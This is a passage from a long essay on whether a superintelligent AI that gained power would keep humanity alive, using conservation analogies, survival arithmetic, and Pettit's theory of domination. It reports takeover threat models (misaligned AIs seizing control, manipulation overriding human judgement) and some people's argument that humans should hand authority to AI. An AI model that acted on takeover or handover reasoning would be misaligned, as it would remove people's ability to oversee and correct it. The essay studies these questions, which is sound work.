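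The criticism is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-run security forces could prevent protest. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while institutions still need people. Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause severe social disruption, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

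People need something they can withhold in order to bargain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes an AI that is misaligned, greedy and stronger than people, and still predicts that it would take only part of what they produce. If people can flee, taking everything drives them away and reduces the AI's future income. If they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would make plundering them unprofitable.

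The reasoning is sound for an AI that has a use for what people produce, but a superintelligence with better machines may have no use for it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) concludes that an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it after failures is limited by human survival, while a sufficiently autonomous one can keep expanding as the human population declines.

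Kulveit and colleagues see being needed as people's main protection, yet *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives usefulness as the reason farm animals suffer. Both can be right, because usefulness protects those who can withhold it, and workers can go on strike but cattle cannot. A humanity that was no use to a superintelligence would be safe from exploitation but would have no bargaining power.

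Being able to speak would still help people even then. Managers learn that warblers are short of habitat by counting the birds every few years, whereas people could report a shortage the same day. But a report helps only if the custodian wants to hear it, and a very persuasive custodian could make people content with less. Kulveit and colleagues warn of AI-driven manipulation that could reliably override human judgement.

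A more basic problem with the comparison is that humans are persons, while conservationists usually measure success by the population. Kākāpō staff accepted that more chicks would die when they reduced their care, and could still call the season a success. One exchange under the LessWrong essay applies similar reasoning to people, suggesting that a stingy superintelligence could let humanity die and restart it later from genetic data, with AIs posing as the first human society and internet archives supplying the culture. The author acknowledges that this "kills the presently living humans" while preserving humanity's future.

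Wildlife managers would call that a reintroduction, but for the people who died it would be no different from extinction. Even a gentler custodian might choose whom to keep. Van Belle, for example, imagines a pleasant reserve for all humans or "at least all 'good' humans". A species can be safe even when many of its members are not, so a standard that is good enough for warblers is too low for people.

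### A custodian that is also the threat

Some writers doubt that an AI would act as humanity's custodian at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought which holds that a superintelligence outside human control would almost certainly end civilisation, and probably all human life. If that is right, the extinct dodo is a better comparison for humanity than a conservation-reliant species.

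If people did survive, having a custodian that was also their main threat would not be unusual among conservation-reliant species. Humans protect the warbler and the salmon, but they also suppressed the fires the warbler needs and dammed the salmon's rivers. Human custodians are divided, however. When an American agency neglects a species, a charity can sue it, a court can overrule it and voters can replace the government. A single superintelligence would have no such outsiders to check it. Several AIs might restrain one another, but they might also compete for the land and energy that people need.

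A superintelligence would also be better than any wildlife agency at removing the causes of dependence. It should be able to cure people's diseases, teach them to farm and help them build power stations they can run themselves. If people still needed supplies after a century of its care, the most likely explanation would be that the AI or the people preferred it that way. Their dependence would then be more like that of the salmon behind a dam than that of the ferret threatened by plague.

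People's need for the superintelligence's restraint would be much harder to remove. Teaching people to farm would not stop a stronger party from taking the farms. The superintelligence would have to make people roughly its equals or permanently give up the power to harm them.

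## Would an AI go on choosing to keep humanity?

If a superintelligence gained the power to end humanity, people would survive only if it chose to spare them then and kept choosing to for as long as they depended on it. Writers on AI have argued mostly about the first decision. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seize control. It counts only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover, so the estimate is little guide to whether humanity would survive for 3,000 years.

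### The price of sparing people

The hopeful argument is that keeping people would require so little of an AI that slight concern for them would be enough. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, puts figures on this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He guesses that killing everyone would add between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's resources. The main gain would be speed, because building up industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month.

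A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more on many goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences may be just as messy, and he sees no good reason to be confident that it would care less than that about the civilisation that created it.

Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Such an AI would have other uses for the energy in living things and for the sunlight that keeps Earth from freezing. It might also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. Soares accepts that an AI that liked having people around would keep them. But he thinks that giving an AI even a tiny concern for people that would last as it grew more capable is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

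In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the abundance of other resources in the solar system would not keep people safe. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate, would not notice the loss of $77, but he would still have to want to give it to a stranger.

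Yudkowsky's example refutes the argument from size alone, but it is weaker against Christiano's argument, which also makes survival depend on what the AI wants. The two men disagree about how likely an AI is to have even a very small amount of concern for people. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because other powerful beings might reward them for it. A commenter under his notes puts the chance at 10% to 15%, and no observation so far can settle the disagreement.

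How much an AI cared about people would also affect how they lived. Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth's environment would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, and keeping people only as software perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared too little to spare the larger share might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter.

Humanity's long-term survival also depends on whom the AI cares about. The utopia in the full title of *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, an online discussion to which Christiano contributed, is for "existing humans". An AI that was kind only to the people it found alive could treat them all well and still let humanity end, because it would have no reason to make room for their children. This would matter less if its medicine kept them alive indefinitely. Otherwise, the AI would also have to care about people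 who don't exist yet.

### What people do with the nature they preserve

Conservation is the best available evidence of how a stronger species treats weaker ones that it wants to keep. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it offers little reassurance, mainly because an AI would probably develop strange desires of its own and have no wish to conserve anything. It adds that people could still fare badly even if an AI did somehow acquire a humanlike wish to protect nature.

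People's wish to preserve nature often loses when it conflicts with another goal, though according to the supplement, better technology might remove many of those conflicts. People are also keener to preserve animals they find beautiful or interesting. Pandas have passionate defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little public attention. Many people would be glad to see malaria-carrying mosquitoes disappear.

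The supplement's most original point is that people might keep a species but change it. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the flesh. If people had the technology, they might make the larvae inject an anaesthetic, or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. An AI might similarly find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people who never felt lonely or who had no music. A keeper weighs preservation alongside all its other values, so it may change whatever it dislikes in what it keeps.

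The record of conservation also gives some reason for hope. People have put up fences for Robbins' cinquefoil and replanted forest for Kirtland's warbler, though neither species is of much use to them. Appealing animals get more money, but conservationists have protected other species too.

That record would not reassure anyone whose survival depended on a custodian, since many threatened species still get no recorded help. But to an AI that people had built and trained on their writing, humanity would be more like the panda than the earwig. Such an AI would be less likely to neglect people but more likely to alter them, because a custodian that finds people interesting may have opinions about how they should be. Greenblatt also mentions the possibility that an AI might end up with preferences about people in particular, because they feature so heavily in its training. He thinks such preferences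 are unlikely to cause many deaths, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

Conservationists have mostly tried to keep species as they were. When care has changed animals, as hand-rearing may have changed male kākāpō, the change was usually accidental and staff tried to correct it. This is weak evidence against the supplement's prediction, since people may hold back partly because nobody can yet redesign a wild species cheaply and safely. In the discussion under his post, Soares argues that people who set out to preserve the environment might well try to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust nature to their taste. An AI that treated humanity the same way would keep a copy that differed from the original in whatever ways the AI preferred.

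In his estimates, Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brain to approve of the change. He doesn't count changes that people choose for themselves. By this definition, humanity could be extinct while eight billion healthy and contented people were still living on Earth.

### The arithmetic of renewal

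Suppose h(t) is the chance that the custodian abandons humanity for good in year t, having kept it until then. A lapse that ends in time for people to recover doesn't count. The chance that humanity is still in its care after T years is the product of the chances of getting through each year:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Nobody knows the real values of h(t). The figures in this table only illustrate how the formula behaves when the risk starts at about 0.1% a year.

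| Yearly chance of abandonment | Still kept after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1%, halving every 1,000 years | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, halving every century, plus a constant 0.001% | 81% | 74% | 0% |

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out the general rule for anything that might last forever, from a species to the data on a hard drive. If the yearly risk of loss is constant, however small, the chance of lasting forever is zero. The chance is above zero only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough for the risks across all years to add up to a finite total.

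In the third row, the risk adds up to 10% over the first century, 5% over the second, 2.5% over the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 20%. The chance of lasting forever is then about e^(−0.2), or 82%. (If the risk declined smoothly instead of dropping once a century, it would be 87%.) Eubanks expresses such a total as "years at risk". Here it is 200, because humanity would face the same danger over all of time as in 200 years at the starting rate. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that survival statisticians sometimes call the share of a population that never fails the "cure fraction", which is above zero only when the total risk is finite.

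The last row adds a one-in-100,000 yearly risk that never goes away. This risk makes little difference for thousands of years, but it reduces the chance of survival to about 30% after 100,000 years and to almost nothing after a million.

A commitment can still fail eventually even if the yearly risk of failure keeps falling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a world government that very probably holds power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A custodian's commitment to humanity might become firmer in the same way. If each stage carried a 5% chance of failure, the yearly risk would roughly halve from one stage to the next, but each stage would last twice as long, so the total risk would keep growing. The chance of survival would be about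 60% after ten stages, or 10,000 years, and 36% after twenty stages, or 10 million years, and it would approach zero over time. For the lock-in to be permanent, the chance of failure per stage has to shrink as well. Many people would accept the slower kind of failure, though, because 10 million years is far longer than humanity has existed.

People living under such a custodian would find it hard to tell which row of the table applied to them. Managers have looked after Kirtland's warbler for about fifty years without giving up. A custodian with a 1% chance of giving up each year would have a 60% chance of lasting that long, but only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If people began by thinking it equally likely that their AI would never abandon them and that it had a constant 0.1% chance of doing so each year, a thousand years of good care would raise their confidence in the first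 possibility only from 50% to 73%.

### What would raise or lower the risk

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction over 300 years averages about 0.1% a year, but the risk in his account probably starts high and falls, because most of the causes he lists come from the takeover itself or the industrial expansion that follows. How far it would fall depends on at least four things.

The first is whether the AI's values change. Human values have changed partly because people die and their children don't inherit their views exactly. MacAskill points out that an AI need not die. But it might go on learning, and its goals could shift as it did. A strong concern for people could survive a lot of drift. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that AIs would put a weight of more than a thousandth on keeping people alive. If doing so took a billionth of an AI's resources, that concern could shrink a million-fold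 and still be enough. If an AI cared only just enough to keep people alive, even a small drop in its concern could lead it to stop.

An AI's concern for humanity could also be lost when it builds a successor. Yudkowsky argues that an AI content with little could still build an ambitious one to do its work, because that might take the least effort. A caring AI could likewise build a more capable successor that cared slightly less. For a fast-changing AI, the number of successors may matter more than the number of years. If there were a 0.1% chance of losing the concern at each replacement, the chance of keeping it through a thousand replacements would be 37%. Those replacements would take a thousand years if they happened yearly, but only 83 years if they happened monthly.

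Christiano thinks rivalry among AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. If all the AIs slowed down by a few days to protect people, they would lose almost nothing, but if only one did, its rivals might claim a much larger share of the resources. Each AI might therefore be unwilling to slow down alone, even if all of them cared slightly about people. Greenblatt makes the same point about an industrial race in which AIs fail to coordinate.

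The danger from rivalry would fall if one AI dominated the others or if all of them agreed on terms. MacAskill adds a third possibility, that defence becomes so much easier than attack that nobody can take anything from anyone else. He thinks this could happen once different groups had settled different star systems. People would still have to survive until then, and their star system would have to belong to an AI that wanted to keep them.

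The last factor is opportunity cost, meaning what the AI gives up by leaving resources to people. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of the supplement, notes that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. People had found a better means of transport, which was enough to cause the fall even if they liked horses as much as before. The horses that remained were mostly those that somebody still enjoyed or had work for. If there had been artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, people would have kept even fewer real ones. A superintelligence that enjoyed having people around might similarly invent something it enjoyed more.

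A commenter under Greenblatt's notes gives an example that helps test how serious this is. Imagine an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from free use of a star. If it killed eight billion people to free up the Sun, it would lose eight million times as much as it gained, so inventions would have to make a star eight million times as valuable to it before the killing became worthwhile. Almost no invention could do that, but a much smaller increase could be enough for an AI with a weaker objection to killing. Even the strong objection would not oblige an AI to support future generations.

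Opportunity cost can also fall. Christiano and Greenblatt both think sparing people would hinder the AI mainly by delaying its early expansion, which would happen only once. As the AI spread to other stars, Earth would become a smaller and smaller part of what it owned. If the AI gave people a fixed share of its resources, that share would soon be more than they needed. But if it compared each use of Earth with the best alternative, as people did with horses, its growing wealth would protect humanity much less.

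### An AI that could fix its own goals

No human institution can ensure that its successors will want what its founders wanted. The agencies that look after Kirtland's warbler signed a memorandum with an expiry date, and American administrations have reversed each other's rules on threatened species. MacAskill describes how an AI could do better. Its makers would train it with the goal of enforcing some constitution, give it enough power to do that, and store copies in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, somebody could reload the original to check whether they were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the US Constitution means.

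If such a constitution required the AI to care for people, it could lower h(t) in a way that no government promise can. Even without a constitution, an AI might act to preserve its own concern for people, since an agent that wants something usually has reason to make sure it keeps wanting it. But a very slight concern might not be worth the effort. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never act on their smallest priorities, even those that would take few resources, and he considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would neglect people in the same way.

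Stored copies also protect against some failures better than others. Eubanks shows that adding one backup a year can give data a real chance of lasting forever if the backups fail independently and nothing can destroy them all at once. Copies of an AI in different places would be independent in a fire or an earthquake, but not if they all had the same flaw in their goals. Checking each copy against the original would not detect that flaw, because the original would have it too. Eubanks adds that a lone intelligent system that can modify itself faces a further difficulty, which he relates to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can predict whether any given program will ever stop.

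Making an AI's goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. If its makers defined human welfare badly, or if it had decided that loneliness was a defect to remove, people could lose the chance to correct it. MacAskill makes a similar point about people who might one day edit their own beliefs. Someone who chose unshakeable faith in a religion or political party would no longer respond to evidence against it.

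Even stable goals would not eliminate the risk. An AI whose values never changed could still treat people differently once it had a new rival or a better use for their land, just as people bought cars while remaining as fond of horses as ever. Fixed goals would protect humanity forever only if the AI valued keeping people more than any alternative it would ever discover.

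## Is permanent dependence bad even if the care never fails?

Suppose an AI did value people above every alternative it would ever discover, so that nobody had reason to fear it would abandon them. Humanity would be safe forever, but its survival would still depend on the AI's choice. Many people feel that something would be wrong with this. Some philosophers object to the dependence itself, and others to the custodian's power.

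### Animals that will never be independent

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, holds that people should stop bringing domesticated animals into existence, even pets that their owners love. A dog's owner decides when it eats, where it sleeps and whether it goes outside, and the dog never outgrows this dependence as a child does. Breeders have also selected dogs for traits such as docility, which suit people but leave the dogs less able to live on their own. Francione thinks people owe good care to the animals already alive. But he and Anna Charlton have written that if only two dogs were left, they would not let those dogs breed to provide people with more pets.

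Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reply in *Zoopolis* (2011), a political theory of animal rights, that dependence is part of every life. Everyone starts as an infant, and most people need help again when they are ill or old. In their view, dependence becomes degrading when others use it as an excuse to ignore or exploit the dependent. They borrow from disability advocates the idea that a good carer learns what the dependent wants, which for animals means reading their behaviour. They would treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens. They add that phasing these animals out would take much coercion, since people would have to stop them from mating.

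Donaldson and Kymlicka seem right that dependence is not bad in itself. If needing lifelong care made it wrong to create a life, it would be wrong to have a child who would always need care, and few people believe that. Francione has a stronger argument when he asks why the animals are dependent. A pug struggles to breathe because buyers like flat faces, and the pug gains nothing from having one.

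Both sides' views can be extended to managed wildlife, though neither was writing mainly about it. Francione's objection would apply to the Guam kingfisher when it lived only in zoos, unless captive breeding was a way to return it to life without keepers, but not to Kirtland's warbler, which breeds without help in forest that people plant. Francione also gives rights to individual animals, so he could not justify breeding them merely to preserve a species.

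Donaldson and Kymlicka think of wild animals as sovereign communities. Outsiders may help them, as one country helps another after an earthquake, provided that the help leaves them able to run their own lives. Burning forest for the warbler easily meets this condition, and since people put out the natural fires, it is closer to making up for a harm than to giving aid. Moving kākāpō eggs to incubators and rearing chicks by hand is harder to reconcile with sovereignty. Birds so closely involved with people might instead be owed something more like citizenship, including some attention to what they want. When managers reduced the corn they fed Japan's cranes, the birds went to dairy farms, which was a fairly clear sign of what they wanted, though the farmers' wishes mattered too.

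If an AI cared for humanity, Francione's principle would make it wrong for people to have children, however happy the children were, because they too would depend on the AI for life. This odd result is a reason to doubt the principle. His worry about selective breeding applies better to people. An AI that bred people to its own taste, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, would be treating them as breeders treat dogs, and people could object to that even if they never went hungry.

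### What a species loses when it is no longer wild

Some philosophers think management takes something from a wild species even when every animal thrives. In his 1982 paper *Faking Nature*, Robert Elliot compared a restored landscape to a forged painting. He argued that even a perfect copy is worth less, because people value a wild place partly for how it came about. A decade later, Eric Katz argued that restored nature is an artefact and that restoring it is another way for people to dominate nature.

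Most of the breeding habitat of Kirtland's warbler is now planted, so if origins matter this much, the species has already lost a great deal. But it is hard to see how the warbler itself is worse off in a planted stand than in one that grew back after a fire. The loss is to people who wanted the bird to live without their help.

"Wild" can also mean self-directed, and in that sense the warbler is about as wild as ever. It picks its own mate, raises its own young and finds its own way to the Bahamas. The kākāpō has lost more of that independence. The male that grew too attached to people to mate lost an ability that mattered to his own life, which is bad for him whether or not untouched nature has value.

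Self-direction is the sense of "wild" that matters for people. If an AI kept humanity, people might live much as the warbler does, running their own affairs in a habitat that someone else maintains. Whether they would be free depends on how one defines freedom.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which is subjection to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. He has spent three decades reviving this idea from ancient Rome. The Romans contrasted the free person, or *liber*, with the slave, who lived under a master, or *dominus*. A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all day, but he was still dominated because he did so only with the master's permission.

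To show what is distinctive about this idea, Pettit compares it with two rivals in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*.

| Theory | When a choice is unfree |
|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes | Something blocks the option that the person wants |
| Isaiah Berlin | Other people interfere with any of the options, wanted or not |
| Pettit | Someone else could interfere with any of the options at will |

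Berlin objected that, on the Hobbesian view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The same objection applies to an AI that shaped people's wishes until they wanted only what it gave them. Berlin therefore pictured freedom as a set of open doors, including doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. If there is one, people go through only with his permission, even if he never shuts a door.

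Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* gives three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere;
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference includes force, but also attaching a penalty to an option or deceiving someone about what the options are. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", meaning that the person on the receiving end has no control over the interference. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. The friend does not dominate him, because she restricts his choices on his terms. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided he drank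 too much.

Nobody can have complete protection from everyone else, so Pettit needs a standard for how much is enough. Under his "eyeball test", people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. For governments, which interfere with everybody, he proposes a "tough-luck test". Citizens should share control of the state equally enough that those who lose a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, have reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile will.

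### A friendly AI as master

Sparrow, the philosopher who took up Minsky's remark about pets, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered steps before criticising it. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
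3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes the first three steps from Pettit and concentrates on defending the fourth. Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Sparrow sees some merit in the reply that the AI might ask people what they wanted and carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. But citizens can overthrow a government whose reasons don't convince them, while writers on superintelligence mostly assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Such an AI would follow people's wishes only for as long as it chose to.

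A more ambitious proposal is to build an AI that would never want to harm people and would never want to change that about itself. Sparrow admits that this case pushes the theory to its limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it ever wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against them, presumably because its design made such a wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. Any mistakes in its motives would also be permanent.

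Pettit's theory allows for a distinction, though a thin one, between an AI that never will want to harm people and one that never can. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an internal check on the powerful if it makes them unable to act, as a phobia does. Someone who merely thinks stabbing is wrong still has the power to stab people, but someone who cannot bring himself to touch a knife does not. An AI with the equivalent of a phobia about harming people might therefore satisfy Pettit on that point, but it would also need a phobia about overruling them. Even an AI that could not wish anyone ill might still interfere constantly for people's own good, and Pettit considers such paternalism a model case of domination.

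Sparrow adds that people could never pass the eyeball test with a superintelligence, because they would not be its equals. They would pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react. If everyone knew that the care could never fail, much of this worry would disappear. His main objection would remain, because he thinks the AI's power makes people unfree whether or not it frightens them. He accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat.

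### The same argument about God

Luck objects that if Sparrow's argument is sound, people should also hope that there is no God, however good. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, with a perfect goodness that follows from this knowledge and freedom. His objection requires only that God could interfere in the world, not that God ever has.

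Each of Sparrow's points then applies to God. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does. They could not overthrow God, even if God consulted them about everything. Nor could they look God in the eye as an equal. Luck also uses the parallel to answer Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine with fixed desires would be an agent. A perfectly good God cannot want to do wrong, yet believers readily think of God as an agent. Most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too.

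Anyone who wants there to be a good God must therefore reject one of the steps, and Luck rejects the first. He describes two futures in which people grow decadent with the help of a superintelligence, come to fear the rest of the galaxy and decide to attack every civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other thinking life. In the other the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

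He uses parenting as an example. Anca Gheaus, a political philosopher, argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Society tolerates this power, and preventing harm has to be weighed against the freedom lost by preventing it. Someone should step in when a parent burns a child with a cigarette, but not when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly.

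The comparison with God will not persuade people who are content for there to be no God, and some atheists object to the idea of a divine ruler for much the same reason that Sparrow objects to an AI. The comparison is also about what to hope for, since nobody has to decide whether to create God, whereas Sparrow is asking what to build.

Luck's story of the two futures is more persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The AI in it protects third parties from a terrible crime. That may justify giving somebody the power to stop people from committing atrocities, as most people already accept with the police, but not power over everything they do. The parallel with parents is also weak support for permanent power, because children grow up. Luck says he is not arguing that adults are too immature to govern themselves, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the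 right kind of agent to dominate people. He does establish that freedom from domination is one good among several, so Sparrow's argument can't settle the matter without an account of what people would get in return.

### Can anyone escape domination?

Simpson objects more radically that nobody could ever have the freedom Pettit describes. Suppose a slave has three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together but none of whom could do it alone. If one is hostile and two are kind, the slave is at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could join the hostile one. If all three are kind, two would have to turn hostile to endanger him, but he still depends on their goodwill. Everyone is always in this position, because other people could always combine against them, a difficulty philosophers call the coalition problem.

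Simpson argues that the objection also applies to Pettit's remedy. Pettit wants citizens to be strong enough to keep the state in check, but citizens that strong could also crush any individual among them. Simpson concludes that people have to rely on one another's virtue to be free, which Pettit's theory seems to rule out. If Simpson is right, people already lack the freedom Pettit describes, and a superintelligence would replace their many potential masters with one.

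Niko Kolodny, another critic, develops a similar objection. According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, Kolodny thinks that what people really resent is ranking below another person, which makes the attitudes of both parties essential. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald bore Nora only goodwill and regretted the power that the law gave him over her, she would no longer be his subordinate in Kolodny's sense. Pettit would say that Torvald still dominated her, and that only a change in the law could end the domination.

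The two theories give very different results for a humanity kept by an AI. Kolodny holds that only a human being can rank above another human being in the way that matters, so a superintelligence could not subordinate anyone, though the people who controlled it could. Even if one extended his theory to machines, an AI that took no pleasure in its superiority and never asserted it might do no wrong. On Pettit's theory, an AI could dominate people who did not know it existed.

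Pettit replies to the coalition problem by distinguishing what is possible *for* somebody from what is merely possible. An employer who can sack people for their opinions has power over them now, but a crowd of strangers who might one day form a mob does not, because no agent yet exists that could decide to use it. The danger is real, but people should worry about it only as far as it is likely. A crowd can have such power without formal organisation. If someone walks into a café full of racists, and each of them knows that the rest would join in the abuse, they dominate the newcomer together.

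He answers the worry about powerful citizens by distinguishing two kinds of group. Some, like a local council, can make new plans for whatever comes up. Others, like the lifeguards in his example, have a few ready-made plans, such as how to rescue a swimmer caught in a current. The people in a democracy are like the lifeguards. They can control the government through elections, courts and protests, but they have no plan for persecuting a particular neighbour. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to organise an attack on cyclists.

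This reply is fairly convincing for human crowds, which find it hard to act together without a plan. It doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which would be a single agent that knew its own strength and could make any plan it liked. It may also be weak for a group of many AIs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Frank Lovett's idea of a "latent team", a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. AIs that could agree on a plan in seconds would be closer to a latent team than a human crowd is, so dividing power among them would protect people less than dividing it among human institutions.

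Another gap in the theory concerns the slow decline Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no single AI takes charge. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, so people who lost control to an economy that nobody directed would be badly off but, strictly speaking, not dominated. Other theorists in the encyclopedia's survey disagree, and some say markets or whole social systems can dominate. The entry mentions warehouse workers whose hours are set and cut by an algorithm and who usually can't contest its decisions. These workers have lost much the same thing whether or not the software counts as an agent.

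Gerald Gaus tested Pettit's theory with the example of a retired Soviet general who keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. He has no wish to fire them, and nobody knows about him. Gaus thought it absurd to say that everyone on Earth became freer when the general gave them up, though they certainly became safer. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, which defends Pettit's side, accepts that they did become freer. It argues that the general does restrict people's freedom, and that the case is useful because it reveals a failure of the institutions that should have controlled the missiles.

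A superintelligence that left people entirely alone would resemble the general. People who share Gaus's intuition will think that those living under it would be free as long as it didn't interfere. But those living under it would know that it could end everything they had built, so many of them might side with the paper.

### The dispute of November 2026

Executives at the leading AI companies have begun to argue about these questions in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed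 employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't want this, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Similarly, they say, people should drive much less if driverless cars prove safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often spoken up for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human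 oversight.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that if curing cancer requires people to lose all control over the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

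Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug, but Axios stood by its story.

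Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

Some critics were not satisfied. Amodei had said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should be turned over to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even where AI would decide better. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is still reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts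 the whole industry. He argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan for what happens after they build a superintelligence. The only real alternative he knows of is not to build one.

Pettit's theory supports Amodei's distinction up to a point. A driverless car doesn't dominate its passengers, because they and their government control the terms on which it restricts them, much as the drinker controls the terms on which the friend keeps the key. A government of machines that nobody could remove would dominate people. But people could move from the first situation to the second gradually, by delegating driving, then drug design, then software. They might keep the legal right to take each task back after they had lost the ability to do it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance,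 politics or science. People in that position could hardly control a machine's decisions, even if they had the legal right to.

### Three separate complaints

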